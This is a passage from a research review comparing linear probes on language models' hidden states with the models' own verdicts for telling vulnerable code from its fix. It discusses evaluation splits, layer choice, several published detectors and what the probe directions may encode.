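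Keeping a whole project in one fold prevents a probe from scoring well by learning that project's conventions. In paired data every project has equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions, so recognising the project doesn't reveal the label, but recognising how it fixes bugs can. If one project always repairs overflows by calling its own checking function, a probe can learn that the call means "fixed" and rank the project's other pairs correctly without having learned anything about overflows elsewhere. Projects also reuse code, and one vulnerability may affect several functions. Wiryadi and Cichoń and Dmitruk both group their folds by project for this kind of reason.

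Changing projects can greatly affect accuracy. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) tested CodeBERT and Qwen2.5-Coder on closely matched vulnerable and patched code. Accuracy fell by more than 35 points as the code became less like the training data, and a change of project lowered it more than a change of period or flaw pattern.

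Sternfeld and colleagues trained each probe on one model, language and vulnerability class, and held out a random 20% of slightly edited versions of the prompt instead of grouping their data in this way. A probe could therefore be trained on one typo in a prompt and tested on another typo in the same prompt. The resulting AUROC of about 0.70 shows that hidden states help predict which small edits matter, but not that a probe would work on a new task.

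Any data preparation needs the same care. Melo and colleagues rescale the hidden states and reduce them to 50 principal components before fitting the probe. They compute both steps from the training folds alone so that the test functions don't influence the probe before it scores them.

### Choosing a layer without looking at the answers

The best layer is not known in advance, so researchers fit a probe at many layers and keep the one that does best on validation data, which is separate from the final test data. The mean-difference method suits this search because it takes little compute. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare all 32 layers of a model and keeps the earliest one with the highest cross-validated AUROC.

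Wiryadi searched over layers, penalties and four kinds of pooling, using Python functions from four vulnerability classes. The winning settings differed by model:

| Model | Layer | Pooling | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on held-out projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 11 | maximum | 0.841 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21 | sliding-window maximum | 0.838 | 0.821 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 7 | maximum | 0.831 | 0.844 |
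| Devstral-Small | 21 | maximum | 0.846 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 17 | maximum | 0.846 | 0.787 |

The cross-validation scores are the best of many attempts, so they tend to overstate the probe's performance. Devstral's score fell by 0.075 on new projects, though the held-out set has only 152 functions, so chance may explain part of the drop. Choosing among these models by cross-validation would have favored the two that scored lowest on new projects, which tied for first.

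The best layer also varies by task. For DeepSeek-Coder 33B, which has 62 layers, Wiryadi's search selected layer 7 and Sternfeld and colleagues' selected layer 25. The choice may matter less than this gap suggests, because Sternfeld and colleagues found only modest differences in AUROC across layers.

### How far the choices change the result

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these choices most systematically in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They predicted whether a program does what its task requires, not whether it is secure. They fitted directions on pairs of correct and incorrect programs, then used those directions to pick the correct program out of four candidates, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

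They tested 576 configurations, covering every combination of two construction methods (mean difference and PCA), two read-out positions (the last token and the average over the response), three prompt framings for fitting and two for testing, three sources of fitting data, two benchmarks, and four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks were HumanEval, which has 164 short Python problems, and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks that use external libraries.

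No configuration was best throughout. The mean difference generally beat PCA on both benchmarks, but no other construction choice generalised. The best read-out position reversed between the two benchmarks, as the first two rows of the table show. All the figures are for picking the right program, except those in the last row, which come from held-out pairs of the kind used for fitting.

| Setting | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
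|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, neutral prompts, average over response | 71–77% | 50–64% |
| Mean difference, neutral prompts, last token | 48–54% | 65–75% |
| All configurations, fitted on the same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| All configurations, fitted on MBPP+ (another benchmark) | 35% | 43% |
| All configurations, fitted on synthetic tasks | 22% | 42% |
| Mean difference, fitted on ordinary pairs | 56.7% | 52.8% |
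| Mean difference, fitted on pairs with one isolated fault | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| The same, tested on held-out isolated-fault pairs | 83.3% | 71.6% |

The prompt also affected accuracy, in combination with other choices. On BigCodeBench, last-token directions fitted with a prompt that included an instruction to consider correctness scored 63% to 69% when the test prompt also included one, and 37% to 55% when the test prompt was neutral. Across all configurations, the source of the fitting data accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench but 18% on HumanEval, where construction (42%) and the choice of model (40%) mattered more.

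In an ordinary pair, a reference solution and a model's failed attempt may differ in algorithm, style and variable names as well as in the bug. To try to remove these other differences, Ribeiro and colleagues created isolated-fault pairs by making small edits to correct solutions, such as changing `a == b` to `a != b`, and keeping the versions that failed the tests. Directions fitted on these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind very well, but on BigCodeBench they picked the correct program from independent candidates less often than guessing would.

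Part of that failure came from choosing the wrong layer, since selecting it on BigCodeBench itself raised accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%. But even at the best layer for the test data, the direction reached only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for a direction fitted on ordinary pairs. Adding versions with renamed variables and similar harmless changes made almost no difference.

This is a concern for vulnerability research, where the standard training pair is a function and its nearly identical fix. A probe may learn to tell such versions apart and still be poor at judging unrelated functions. The parallel isn't exact, since real security fixes vary more than one-symbol edits, and on HumanEval isolating the fault lowered performance by only about 5 points.

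### Letting the probe learn where to read

Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) introduced AutoProbe in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*. AutoProbe does not fix one layer and token in advance. They had found that the best position for predicting whether generated code works was the very last token for DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder, but the last token of the code itself for Code Llama.

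AutoProbe collects hidden states from evenly spaced layers at four tokens (the first and last of the whole response, and the first and last of the code). It gives each state a learned weight that can vary between inputs, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes the weighted combination to a small classifier. The weights and the classifier train together on the same labels.

AutoProbe correctly predicted the security of 82% to 91% of generated programs across six models, compared with 73% to 87% for a probe fixed on the last token of the last layer. AutoProbe's lead ranged from 1 percentage point for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B to 13 for Code Llama 13B. Its advantage was less consistent when the probes predicted whether short programs worked, and the fixed probe was more accurate for two of the six models.

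Vu and colleagues also tested AutoProbe with parts removed or replaced, using one model (Code Gemma) and one benchmark. Without the learned weights, F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.69. Replacing the MLP classifier with logistic regression gave 0.77, and combining the states by their maximum gave 0.79. The test set was 10% of the benchmark, roughly 500 programs with ten per task, so differences of 0.01 to 0.03 could easily be due to chance. The gain from learning where to read is more convincing. Reading every token instead of four lowered F1 and made training take over 100 times as long.

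The security labels came from two static analysers, Bandit and CodeQL, which search code for known dangerous patterns. AutoProbe's security scores therefore measure how well hidden states predict those tools' warnings, including any false alarms. Code counts as secure if both tools miss its flaws.

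## Do hidden states separate vulnerable code from its fix when the model's answer does not?

Hidden states separate vulnerable functions from their fixes to some extent. In several studies, a probe did this better than the same model did when asked for a verdict. But the verdicts were mostly close to chance, so a probe could beat them without being accurate. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, ranging from about 50 in one study to several thousand in another, while the prompted model was given a handful at most.

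### Nine classes, asked and probed

Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, compared the two methods on SVEN, a public dataset of vulnerable functions and their fixes. Four of its nine classes are mostly Python code and five are mostly C. The prompt described the class of flaw, gave two vulnerable and two secure examples, and asked for a yes or no about a new function. For each class, the researchers also trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token, using about 50 to 150 functions. (They built the probes mainly to steer models towards writing safer code.)

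When prompted, the 3B, 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder classified 51%, 49% and 40% of functions correctly, while probes on their hidden states classified 69%, 79% and 82% correctly. The 14B model's score was low partly because of formatting problems, which left it without a usable answer about a quarter of the time. About 55% of its usable answers were right. Removing the four examples from the prompt lowered the probes' accuracy to 66%, 68% and 75%, so the examples made the hidden states more informative even though the models' answers stayed near chance.

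The table shows the 7B model's results by class.

| Class | Verdict right on vulnerable code | Verdict right on secure code | Average | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-22, path traversal | 43% | 53% | 48% | 80% |
| CWE-78, command injection | 66% | 72% | 69% | 90% |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 44% | 42% | 43% | 90% |
| CWE-89, SQL injection | 1% | 69% | 35% | 90% |
| CWE-125, out-of-bounds read | 12% | 77% | 45% | 60% |
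| CWE-190, integer overflow | 8% | 100% | 54% | 80% |
| CWE-416, use after free | 2% | 96% | 49% | 70% |
| CWE-476, null pointer dereference | 13% | 84% | 49% | 70% |
| CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | 15% | 73% | 44% | 80% |

In the five C classes (the last five rows), the model judged nearly every function safe. Their averages (44% to 54%) are about the same as those for path traversal and cross-site scripting, although all five would look like blind spots if we counted only missed flaws. For SQL injection, the model flagged about 30% of the fixed functions and 1% of the vulnerable ones, so its verdicts did distinguish the two groups, but in the wrong direction.

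These patterns depend as much on the model as on the vulnerability class. The 32B version of Qwen2.5-Coder caught 99% of the SQL injections that the 7B version almost always missed, but it caught at most 2% of the flaws in any class of C vulnerability. CodeLlama 7B flagged every out-of-bounds write, but the 13B version flagged only a fifth of them.

The probes' accuracy across vulnerability classes doesn't track the model's errors. The model's verdicts in the table are worst for SQL injection, where the probe ties for its best score, while the probe does worst on out-of-bounds reads. However, every probe score by class is a multiple of ten percentage points, which suggests about ten test functions per class. With so few, the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 98% for a score of 90%, and 31% to 83% for a score of 60%. Yu and colleagues also appear to have swapped the labels on their two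 tables of probe results by class. The probe scores above come from the table whose average matches the 79% they report for the 7B model.

They drew training and test functions at random within each class, and they don't report keeping pairs or projects together. Some of the probes' accuracy may therefore come from training on code closely related to the test functions.

### Real vulnerabilities of unfamiliar classes

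Wiryadi guarded against this by keeping each project on one side of the train-test split. The five probes, trained on SVEN's four Python classes, correctly classified 72% to 77% of held-out functions from those classes, compared with 49% to 52% for the prompted models. As a harder test, Wiryadi then applied the probes, without retraining, to real Python vulnerabilities from the PatchEval dataset whose classes were absent from the training data. In 147 cases, the fix changed only one function, which gives a clean pair of vulnerable and fixed code.

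The table shows how often each method scored the vulnerable function above its fix. For the prompted model, the score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no", which Wiryadi computed from the model's logits (its raw scores for possible next tokens).

| Model | Probe | Direct question | With examples | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61% | 44% | 45% | 58% |
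| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66% | 49% | 57% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 61% | 34% | 35% | 45% |
| Devstral-Small | 67% | 49% | 46% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63% | 50% | 49% | 56% |

All five probes beat chance, and each scored higher than its own model's answers under every prompt. But the lead over answers given after written reasoning (chain-of-thought) was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. For the other four models it ranged from 3 to 14 points, and 147 pairs are too few to confirm differences of that size. The evidence is clearer for direct questions, where the probe's lead was significant for three models, and for questions with examples, where it was significant for four.

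The models' written verdicts were much less useful than the probabilities. Depending on the model and prompt, the verdict was the same for both functions in 72% to 97% of pairs and right about both in only 1% to 13%. Written reasoning helped somewhat, reducing the share of identical verdicts from 90–97% to 72–86%.

DeepSeek-Coder's 34% is well below chance. Reversing its ranking would give 66%, which is higher than its probe's score, but someone would need labelled pairs to know to reverse it, so the prompted method would then depend on labels too. One possible reason for the low score is that fixes often add security-related code, which could make a function look more dangerous to the model, though Wiryadi did not test this.

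On PatchEval cases from the four familiar classes, the probes ranked 64% to 80% of pairs correctly. Those cases include fixes that changed several functions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with the 61% to 67% above. Wiryadi also reports that the probes scored at chance in preliminary runs on classes found mainly in C and C++, and leaves open whether the language, the sample size or the type of flaw was responsible. The language can't be the whole explanation, because other probes trained on C and C++ pairs do work, including the most elaborate one so far.

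### A detector that never asks for a verdict

In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) built a four-step vulnerability detector that uses a model's hidden states rather than its answer.

1. REVA builds a prompt from the function and its security context. This includes a prepared description of the project's threats (such as which inputs an attacker controls), warnings from the static analyser Semgrep, the places that call the function, and relevant types and macros. The median prompt has 3,840 tokens, of which about 600 are the function.
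2. The language model processes the prompt once and generates no text. It stops after the deepest of four chosen layers, which lie between 38% and 85% of the way through the model.
3. REVA keeps the hidden states of the function's own tokens at those four layers. It reduces each state to 1,024 numbers and joins the four, so each token has 4,096 numbers.
4. A probe with eight attention heads decides how much weight each token gets, pools the tokens and produces a risk score.

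The probe trains on 3,789 PrimeVul pairs, both to classify each function correctly and to score the vulnerable version above its fixed version. At test time it receives one function at a time.

The next table compares REVA with VulTriage, an agentic detector that gathers facts about the code and descriptions of likely flaws, then reasons to a verdict. Both ran with the same three open models on PrimeVul's 435 test pairs.

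| Model and method | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Both right | Reversed | Net score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B, REVA | 58.9% | 41% | 20% | 3% | 18 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B, VulTriage | 53.6% | 76% | 14% | 7% | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, REVA | 59.5% | 41% | 22% | 3% | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, VulTriage | 53.9% | 75% | 16% | 8% | 8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, REVA | 60.0% | 40% | 22% | 2% | 20 |
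| GLM-5.3-Flash, VulTriage | 59.2% | 46% | 26% | 8% | 18 |

When Lbath and Amini gave the same models the same prompt and asked for a yes or no, accuracy was close to chance, 7.4 to 8.7 points below the probe's. Reasoning can close most of that gap in at least one model. On GLM-5.3-Flash, the probe leads VulTriage by 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 3.8. But the probe takes about one second per function, compared with six minutes for VulTriage.

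Lbath and Amini also removed or replaced parts of REVA and measured the change on validation data, using Muse-Glimmer-30B:

| Change | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the tokens in place of attention pooling | 4.2 points |
| One layer, no standardisation, or no ranking term in training | 0.4 to 1.5 points |
| No repository context | 1.0 point |
| Function alone in the prompt | 1.9 points |

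Only the first of these losses was statistically significant. Lbath and Amini think it occurs because the evidence is in a few tokens, which an average over 600 would dilute. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't show whether those tokens are the flaw itself or a pattern common in repaired code. The losses in the last two rows are small, so REVA's elaborate context has no demonstrated benefit on PrimeVul, whose functions are short. It may matter more for flaws that span several functions.

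In cross-validation, testing on projects absent from training lowered accuracy by only 1.3 to 2.7 points. The drop was larger on the final test set, where accuracy on GLM-5.3-Flash fell to 60.0% from 66.2% in cross-validation. PrimeVul's test functions are newer than its training functions, so Lbath and Amini suspect that changes in the code over time caused this drop.

### How good is 60%?

REVA on GLM-5.3-Flash catches 60% of the vulnerable functions and flags 40% of the fixed ones. Its accuracy on a balanced test is therefore 60%, a small gain over the 50% expected from guessing. If 3% of functions were vulnerable, as in PrimeVul as a whole, and the same rates applied, 10,000 functions would produce 180 correct flags and 3,880 false alarms, or about 22 false alarms for every flaw found. The real ratio could be better or worse, since fixed functions resemble vulnerable ones more than ordinary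 code does.

REVA's probe also gives both versions of a function the same label in about three quarters of pairs. This is the main fault of written verdicts, and probes share it when they have to apply a threshold. The probe's advantage is that it very rarely labels the vulnerable version safe and the fixed version vulnerable.

The net score of REVA's probe, 18 to 20 points, is not far above what the best verdicts achieve. On 200 pairs from the same PrimeVul test set, Cichoń and Dmitruk measured 14 points for both Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-R1. REVA uses different models, so these results don't contradict the gap between its probe and its own models' verdicts. They do show that a model can come close to the probe's score just by answering.

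Higher figures often come from the easier task of ranking within pairs. When Melo and colleagues controlled for length and tried to separate vulnerable from secure functions in general, their best AUROC was 0.648.

### Is the model's threshold in the wrong place?

A probe could outperform the model's answer for at least three reasons. The model may rank the code correctly but answer "yes" too often or too rarely. Its hidden states may contain information that its answer doesn't reflect at all. Or the probe may have learned regularities of the dataset from its labels, which the prompted model was not given.

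Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how to test the first of these. When a model must choose between "yes" and "no", its choice depends on a single number, the margin:

*m* = *u* · *h*

Here *h* is the final hidden state at the answer position, and *u* is the difference between the vectors the model uses to score "yes" and "no". The model answers "yes" if the margin *m* is positive. Like a probe's score, *m* is linear in *h*, but the model's own training fixed its direction, *u*.

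Suppose two vulnerable functions have margins of 5 and 4, and their fixes have margins of 3 and 2. All four are above the threshold of 0, so the model answers "yes" every time and is right half the time. But both vulnerable functions have higher margins than both fixes, so the AUROC is 1, and raising the threshold to 3.5 would make every answer correct.

Villuri and colleagues found nearly this situation in a small model judging whether conclusions followed from logical premises. The model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions and was wrong on half of them. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.96, but the model's output margin alone reached 0.89, so most of the supposedly hidden knowledge was already in the output. Fitting one new threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

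The test compares the margin's AUROC with the probe's. If the margin separates vulnerable code from fixed code well, the model's wrong answers come from a badly placed threshold. If the margin is at chance and the probe isn't, the answer doesn't reflect the information the probe detects. If both are near chance, a linear probe can't recover the distinction from the hidden states.

Models often give vulnerable code and its fix the same verdict. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, tested models on 417 pairs of vulnerable and patched code from the Linux kernel and found accuracies near 50%, with extreme leanings toward one verdict. On the older vulnerabilities in the set, a small DeepSeek-R1 model was right about 96% of the vulnerable code and 5% of the patched code, while GPT-4.1-mini was right about 6% and 94%.

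But the margin test gives a different diagnosis. Cichoń and Dmitruk applied four methods to the same 1,000 C and C++ pairs in six open models and measured within-pair ranking, where ties count as half:

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Written verdict | 50–57% |
| Yes/no logits | 45–55% |
| Activation oracle | 43–52% |
| Linear probe | 81–82% |

A badly placed threshold can explain why both functions in a pair get the same written verdict, but not why the logits fail to rank them, since ranking within a pair uses no threshold. Wiryadi's results with direct questions show the same failure, with the logits ranking 34% to 50% of pairs correctly. Wiryadi concludes that the probabilities carry a signal missing from the written answer. The probabilities do differ between the two versions, but without written reasoning they rarely differ in the right direction more often than chance.

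For these models and prompts, this rules out the threshold as the main cause, but the threshold could still contribute. In Wiryadi's study, written reasoning raised the logits' ranking to 53% or more in four of five models, so a better threshold might help a little when models reason in writing.

### Unexpressed signal, or a lesson from the labels?

The two remaining explanations are harder to separate, and both are plausible. Models have unexpressed knowledge in other settings. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared ways of scoring candidate answers to factual questions, and a probe beat every score based on the model's outputs in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

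However, training on labels can account for much of a probe's performance on vulnerability data. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a second classifier on the same labels and folds, using only weighted counts of the words and symbols in the code (tf-idf). It ranked 73% of pairs correctly without a language model. Word counts alone therefore achieve about 70% of the probe's lead over guessing, but only about half on pairs of nearly equal length. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025), a simple classifier that used only code metrics reached an F1 of 20.3% on PrimeVul, almost the same as the best fine-tuned language model's 20.7%.

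The activation oracle's failure supports the same conclusion. An activation oracle is an add-on trained to answer questions in words about a model's hidden states. This one used states from the same models as the probe but had no labelled examples of vulnerable code. It did no better than chance. The comparison is imperfect because the oracle received only 50 tokens at one layer, while the probe used the whole function.

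If probes outperform the model's own answers only because they are trained on labels, fine-tuning the model on labels should close the gap. Zibaeirad and Vieira fine-tuned three models on five vulnerability datasets, and none of the 15 resulting models scored meaningfully above chance. Training mostly changed which answer the model favoured. Llama 3.1 correctly classified 1% of the vulnerable kernel code and 98% of the patched code when trained on PrimeVul, but 90% and 7% when trained on VDISC. However, these models had to transfer from ordinary function datasets to kernel code with more context, whereas most probes are tested on data much like their training data, so the results are weak evidence of how labels would affect a model tested under the probes' conditions.

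A fair comparison would train several classifiers on the same labels and test them on new projects and new vulnerability classes. One classifier, the probe, would read the model's hidden states, another would read only the text, and a third would read the hidden states of an untrained network with the same architecture. The model itself would also get the labels, through fine-tuning or a fitted threshold. If the text classifier matched the probe, there would be no reason to credit the model's hidden states. If the probe did much better than the other classifiers, that would show that the model's training had made the flaw easier to detect. The model still might not internally classify the code as vulnerable or fixed, because a good representation of code helps any classifier learn.

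The existing studies cover parts of this. Wiryadi tested on unseen classes, but neither Wiryadi, Lbath and Amini, nor Yu and colleagues report a text classifier. Cichoń and Dmitruk include a text classifier and separate projects, but no untrained network and no test on unseen classes. Their probe beats the word-count classifier by 8 to 9 points, or by 14 on pairs of similar length, which is the best available estimate of what the hidden states add. This lead is much smaller than the gap of at least 25 points between the same probe and the model's written verdict.

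## What do hidden states encode about a flaw: its type, its presence, or which version is worse?

Probes on hidden states distinguish types of flaw well, but they only weakly detect whether a single piece of code is vulnerable. They can usually identify the vulnerable version when given both it and its fix. Melo and colleagues tested all three tasks on eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, CodeLlama, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder families. Their main dataset has 1,618 pairs of C code from before and after real security fixes.

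| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which class of flaw? | Vulnerable code of two different classes | Median AUROC 0.877 |
| Is it vulnerable? | Vulnerable and fixed code, each scored alone | Peak AUROC 0.648 |
| Which version is worse? | Vulnerable code and its own fix | 87–88% of pairs in the right order |

For the first two rows, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens, reduced the averages to 50 principal components and fitted a logistic regression. The last row uses the mean-difference direction, which they computed from the unreduced hidden states of training pairs and tested on other pairs.

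Model size made almost no difference. The direction ordered 85.9% of pairs correctly on average in three 7B models and 85.6% in three models of 13B to 15B. A small MLP probe was no better than the linear one at recognising vulnerable code, with an AUROC of 0.635 to 0.644.

### How all three results can hold

A function's position along the direction depends mostly on things other than the flaw, such as what the function does and how its author writes. As an invented example, suppose that the positions of fixed functions average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the flaw shifts a function by 0.55 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.48. Suppose also that the positions and shifts both follow bell curves, and let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard bell curve below *x*.

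Within a pair, everything but the shift cancels, so the order is right whenever the shift is positive:

P(right order) = Φ(0.55 / 0.48) = Φ(1.15) ≈ 0.87

AUROC compares a vulnerable function with an unrelated fixed one. The average gap is still 0.55, but now the differences between functions count too. The variances add up to 1 + (1 + 0.48²) = 2.23, which is a standard deviation of 1.49:

AUROC = Φ(0.55 / 1.49) = Φ(0.37) ≈ 0.64

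One small shift therefore produces both results for vulnerable and fixed code. The high score for telling classes apart also fits, because the variation between functions that hides the flaw also distinguishes a database query from a memory copy.

In the same example, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify about 60% of functions correctly. It would label both versions correctly in about 22% of pairs, label both wrongly in about 1%, and give both the same label in the rest. These figures are close to the results of REVA's probe on other models and data.

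Melo and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is easier to recover as a relation between two versions than as a category. Their claim that the models encode it relationally seems to go too far. A model processes each version separately, so neither hidden state can contain a comparison with the other. The researcher makes the comparison by subtracting one state from the other. In the example, the flaw shifts each function's position, and the shift is hard to detect only because functions differ so much. A detector that could estimate where a function would lie without the flaw could remove some of that variation.

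Reducing the hidden states to principal components may account for part of the gap. Melo and colleagues kept 50 components, which contain 61% of the variation, and a fix that changes one line may move the hidden state mainly in the directions they discarded. Yu and colleagues' probes did better without this reduction. But when Melo and colleagues kept 100 components, their AUROC changed by less than 0.01, so the effect is probably limited.

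*PatchCon* (2026) trains a detector directly on pairs, teaching it to separate each vulnerable function from its own fix. The detector had the best or joint-best paired accuracy in 11 of 12 classes. The gain was largest where the two versions differed least. The number of training pairs did not explain which classes were hard.

### Does separating classes show knowledge of flaws?

Melo and colleagues trained and tested their class probe on vulnerable code only. Code with an SQL injection builds database queries, and code with a buffer overflow usually copies or indexes memory. The probe could separate the two by recognising a database call, even if the hidden states contained nothing about the flaw. Melo and colleagues accept this and describe the result as evidence that models encode what code does.

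In Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of classes could be separated with an AUROC of at least 0.9, but similar memory-safety classes scored only 0.58 to 0.72 against each other. One possible reason is that different flaws, such as out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125) and out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787), occur in similar-looking code. Overlapping labels, such as CWE-787 and the broader CWE-119, may also contribute.

A probe could also use the project as a shortcut. Path traversal flaws probably occur more often in web servers than in image decoders, so a probe that can identify the project can partly predict the class. Pairing doesn't prevent this when the task is to tell two classes apart. Melo and colleagues do not report keeping each project entirely within either the training or the test data for this experiment.

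*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch et al., 2026) reports visible clusters in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B for four kinds of flaw: insecure `eval()` calls, insecure deserialisation, improper memory handling and improper input validation. This study too used only insecure snippets, so its clusters may also reflect what the code does.

Running the class probe on the fixed versions would help show what it detects. If it still labelled repaired query code "SQL injection" with the same confidence, it would be detecting code that runs queries. A drop in confidence after the fix would mean it was picking up something about the flaw. Neither study reports this test. Path traversal would be a good case to try because its safe and vulnerable examples call many of the same functions, according to *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language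 LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026).

Another approach holds the class fixed and tests whether the code is vulnerable. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) did this with Python programs written by Llama 3.1 8B, pairing safe and vulnerable answers to the same prompt. Separate probes for five classes reached 71% to 87% accuracy. Accuracy peaked between layers 9 and 11 for four of the classes and at the last layer for improper certificate validation (CWE-295).

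The classes differed even more in single attention heads. A probe on one head's output reached 65% accuracy for 960 of the model's 1,024 heads on certificate validation, but for none of them on path traversal. Where a flaw's presence is easiest to read therefore depends partly on its class. The accuracies may be too high, because Yan and Yao sampled up to ten answers per prompt and don't report keeping answers to the same prompt on one side of the train-test split. The accuracies also depend on CodeQL's warnings, which supplied the labels.

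### How well a direction transfers between classes

Melo and colleagues found that a direction fitted on some vulnerability classes works fairly well on others, so not every class needs its own. They grouped the classes into four families (memory safety, injection, resource management and information disclosure), fitted a direction on one family and used it to order pairs from another. A direction fitted on buffer overflows correctly ordered 83.9% of information-disclosure pairs and 80.0% of resource-leak pairs.

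The reported average is 83.9% across all families, but only 70% to 75% for transfer involving injection. The average looks slightly too high given the other figures, and may be closer to 80%. The lower figures for injection are unsurprising, because injection flaws usually involve text that the program passes to a database or a shell, while the other families mostly involve memory and other resources.

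These figures are well above the 61% to 67% that Wiryadi found on Python classes absent from training. Wiryadi's probes were tested on both new projects and a new dataset. Melo and colleagues kept pairs together but don't report keeping projects together, so a direction could have been fitted on one project's overflows and tested on the same project's resource leaks.

### A sign of the flaw, or of the edit?

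In paired data, the vulnerable version always comes before an edit and the fixed version after it. Melo and colleagues warn that their direction may partly encode this difference. Fixes often add a check, an early exit or a comment, but so do many edits unrelated to security. Successful transfer between families does not rule this out, since a direction that encoded whether code had been edited would transfer too.

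The obvious control is to apply the direction to code before and after harmless restructuring, where neither version should score as worse. Melo and colleagues say that such data is scarce for C, and the C++ dataset they cite has only 16 examples.

Wendlinger and colleagues offer indirect evidence that security fixes differ from other repairs. They compared directions in hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Within each of five models, the security directions from Python, C++ and Java had similarities of 0.58 to 0.95. The Python security direction had a similarity of only 0.02 to 0.44 with a direction for functional correctness, which was fitted on working and deliberately broken programs. If every repair moved hidden states in the same way, the security and correctness directions would be much more similar.

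However, the overlap was largest in code-specialised models (0.19 to 0.44), which make up most of Melo and colleagues' sample. Wendlinger and colleagues also put both versions in one prompt and read the hidden state at the letter of the chosen answer. Directions from prompts that contain only one version may behave differently.

Other results suggest that probes respond to protections, which fixes usually add. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that their probe was near chance on pairs where the fix removed code. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) reports that models detect vulnerabilities indirectly, through attention heads that respond to safe coding patterns. If so, a "vulnerability" direction could largely measure the absence of familiar safeguards. It would then detect the missing bounds check in `get_value`, but not a flaw whose fix deletes a dangerous line.

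A direction may also encode the usual fix for a vulnerability class. In Yan and Yao's data, safe answers avoid unsafe deserialisation by replacing much the same kind of call each time, while the replacements for code injection vary more. Adding the safe direction to selected attention heads as the model wrote code lowered the share of vulnerable programs by 45 percentage points for deserialisation and 18 for code injection. This evidence is suggestive at best because it covers only five classes.

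Code length could explain some of these results, because the vulnerable versions in Melo and colleagues' main dataset are 20% longer on average. When they removed the effect of length, the AUROC for recognising vulnerable code stayed at 0.64 to 0.66. They say the direction still works after a similar correction, but they give no corrected figure for the 87% to 88% of pairs it put in the right order.

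Averaging over tokens could create a length signal. In many language models, the first token's hidden state has a few enormous values, which appear in an early layer and vanish by the last. A value of 1,000 adds 5 to an average over 200 tokens but only about 4.2 to an average over 240. The resulting direction would be nearly the same in most layers and then disappear. Melo and colleagues' direction fits this pattern. It is almost identical from layer 3 to layer 23 (average cosine similarity 0.993) but unrelated to those earlier directions at layer 27, where it puts only 70% of pairs in the right order. This explanation is a conjecture, but repeating the ranking without the first token would test it.

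Melo and colleagues propose using the direction in code review, where each change has a before and an after version, to flag changes that move code towards the vulnerable end. This requires the direction to distinguish flaws from other edits. But the 87% to 88% figure comes from pairs in which one version is known to be vulnerable. Most changes neither add nor remove a flaw, yet the direction will still place one version closer to the vulnerable end, and its false-alarm rate on such ordinary changes is unknown.

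### Looking for separate features with sparse autoencoders

A single direction can mix several things, such as a missing check, an unusual function call and the length of the code. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state *h* as a much longer list of feature values *c*, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs *h* from that list:

*c* = σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*),  *h* ≈ *W*₂*c*

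The function σ sets values below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b* to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping few features active. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to one recognisable concept.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on security vulnerabilities. When the researchers set the feature to five times its highest observed value, the model wrote a buffer overflow and failed to free memory. The feature also activates on images of people bypassing security measures, so it is much broader than a single class of flaw.

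Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained sparse autoencoders specifically for vulnerability detection. They trained the autoencoder together with a classifier that reads its features, using labelled code, so that it keeps features that help to recognise flaws. The table gives their results for CodeLlama 7B as the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well verdicts agree with labels and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

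| Method | BigVul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Autoencoder trained without labels | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| SAGE | 0.79 | 0.24 |

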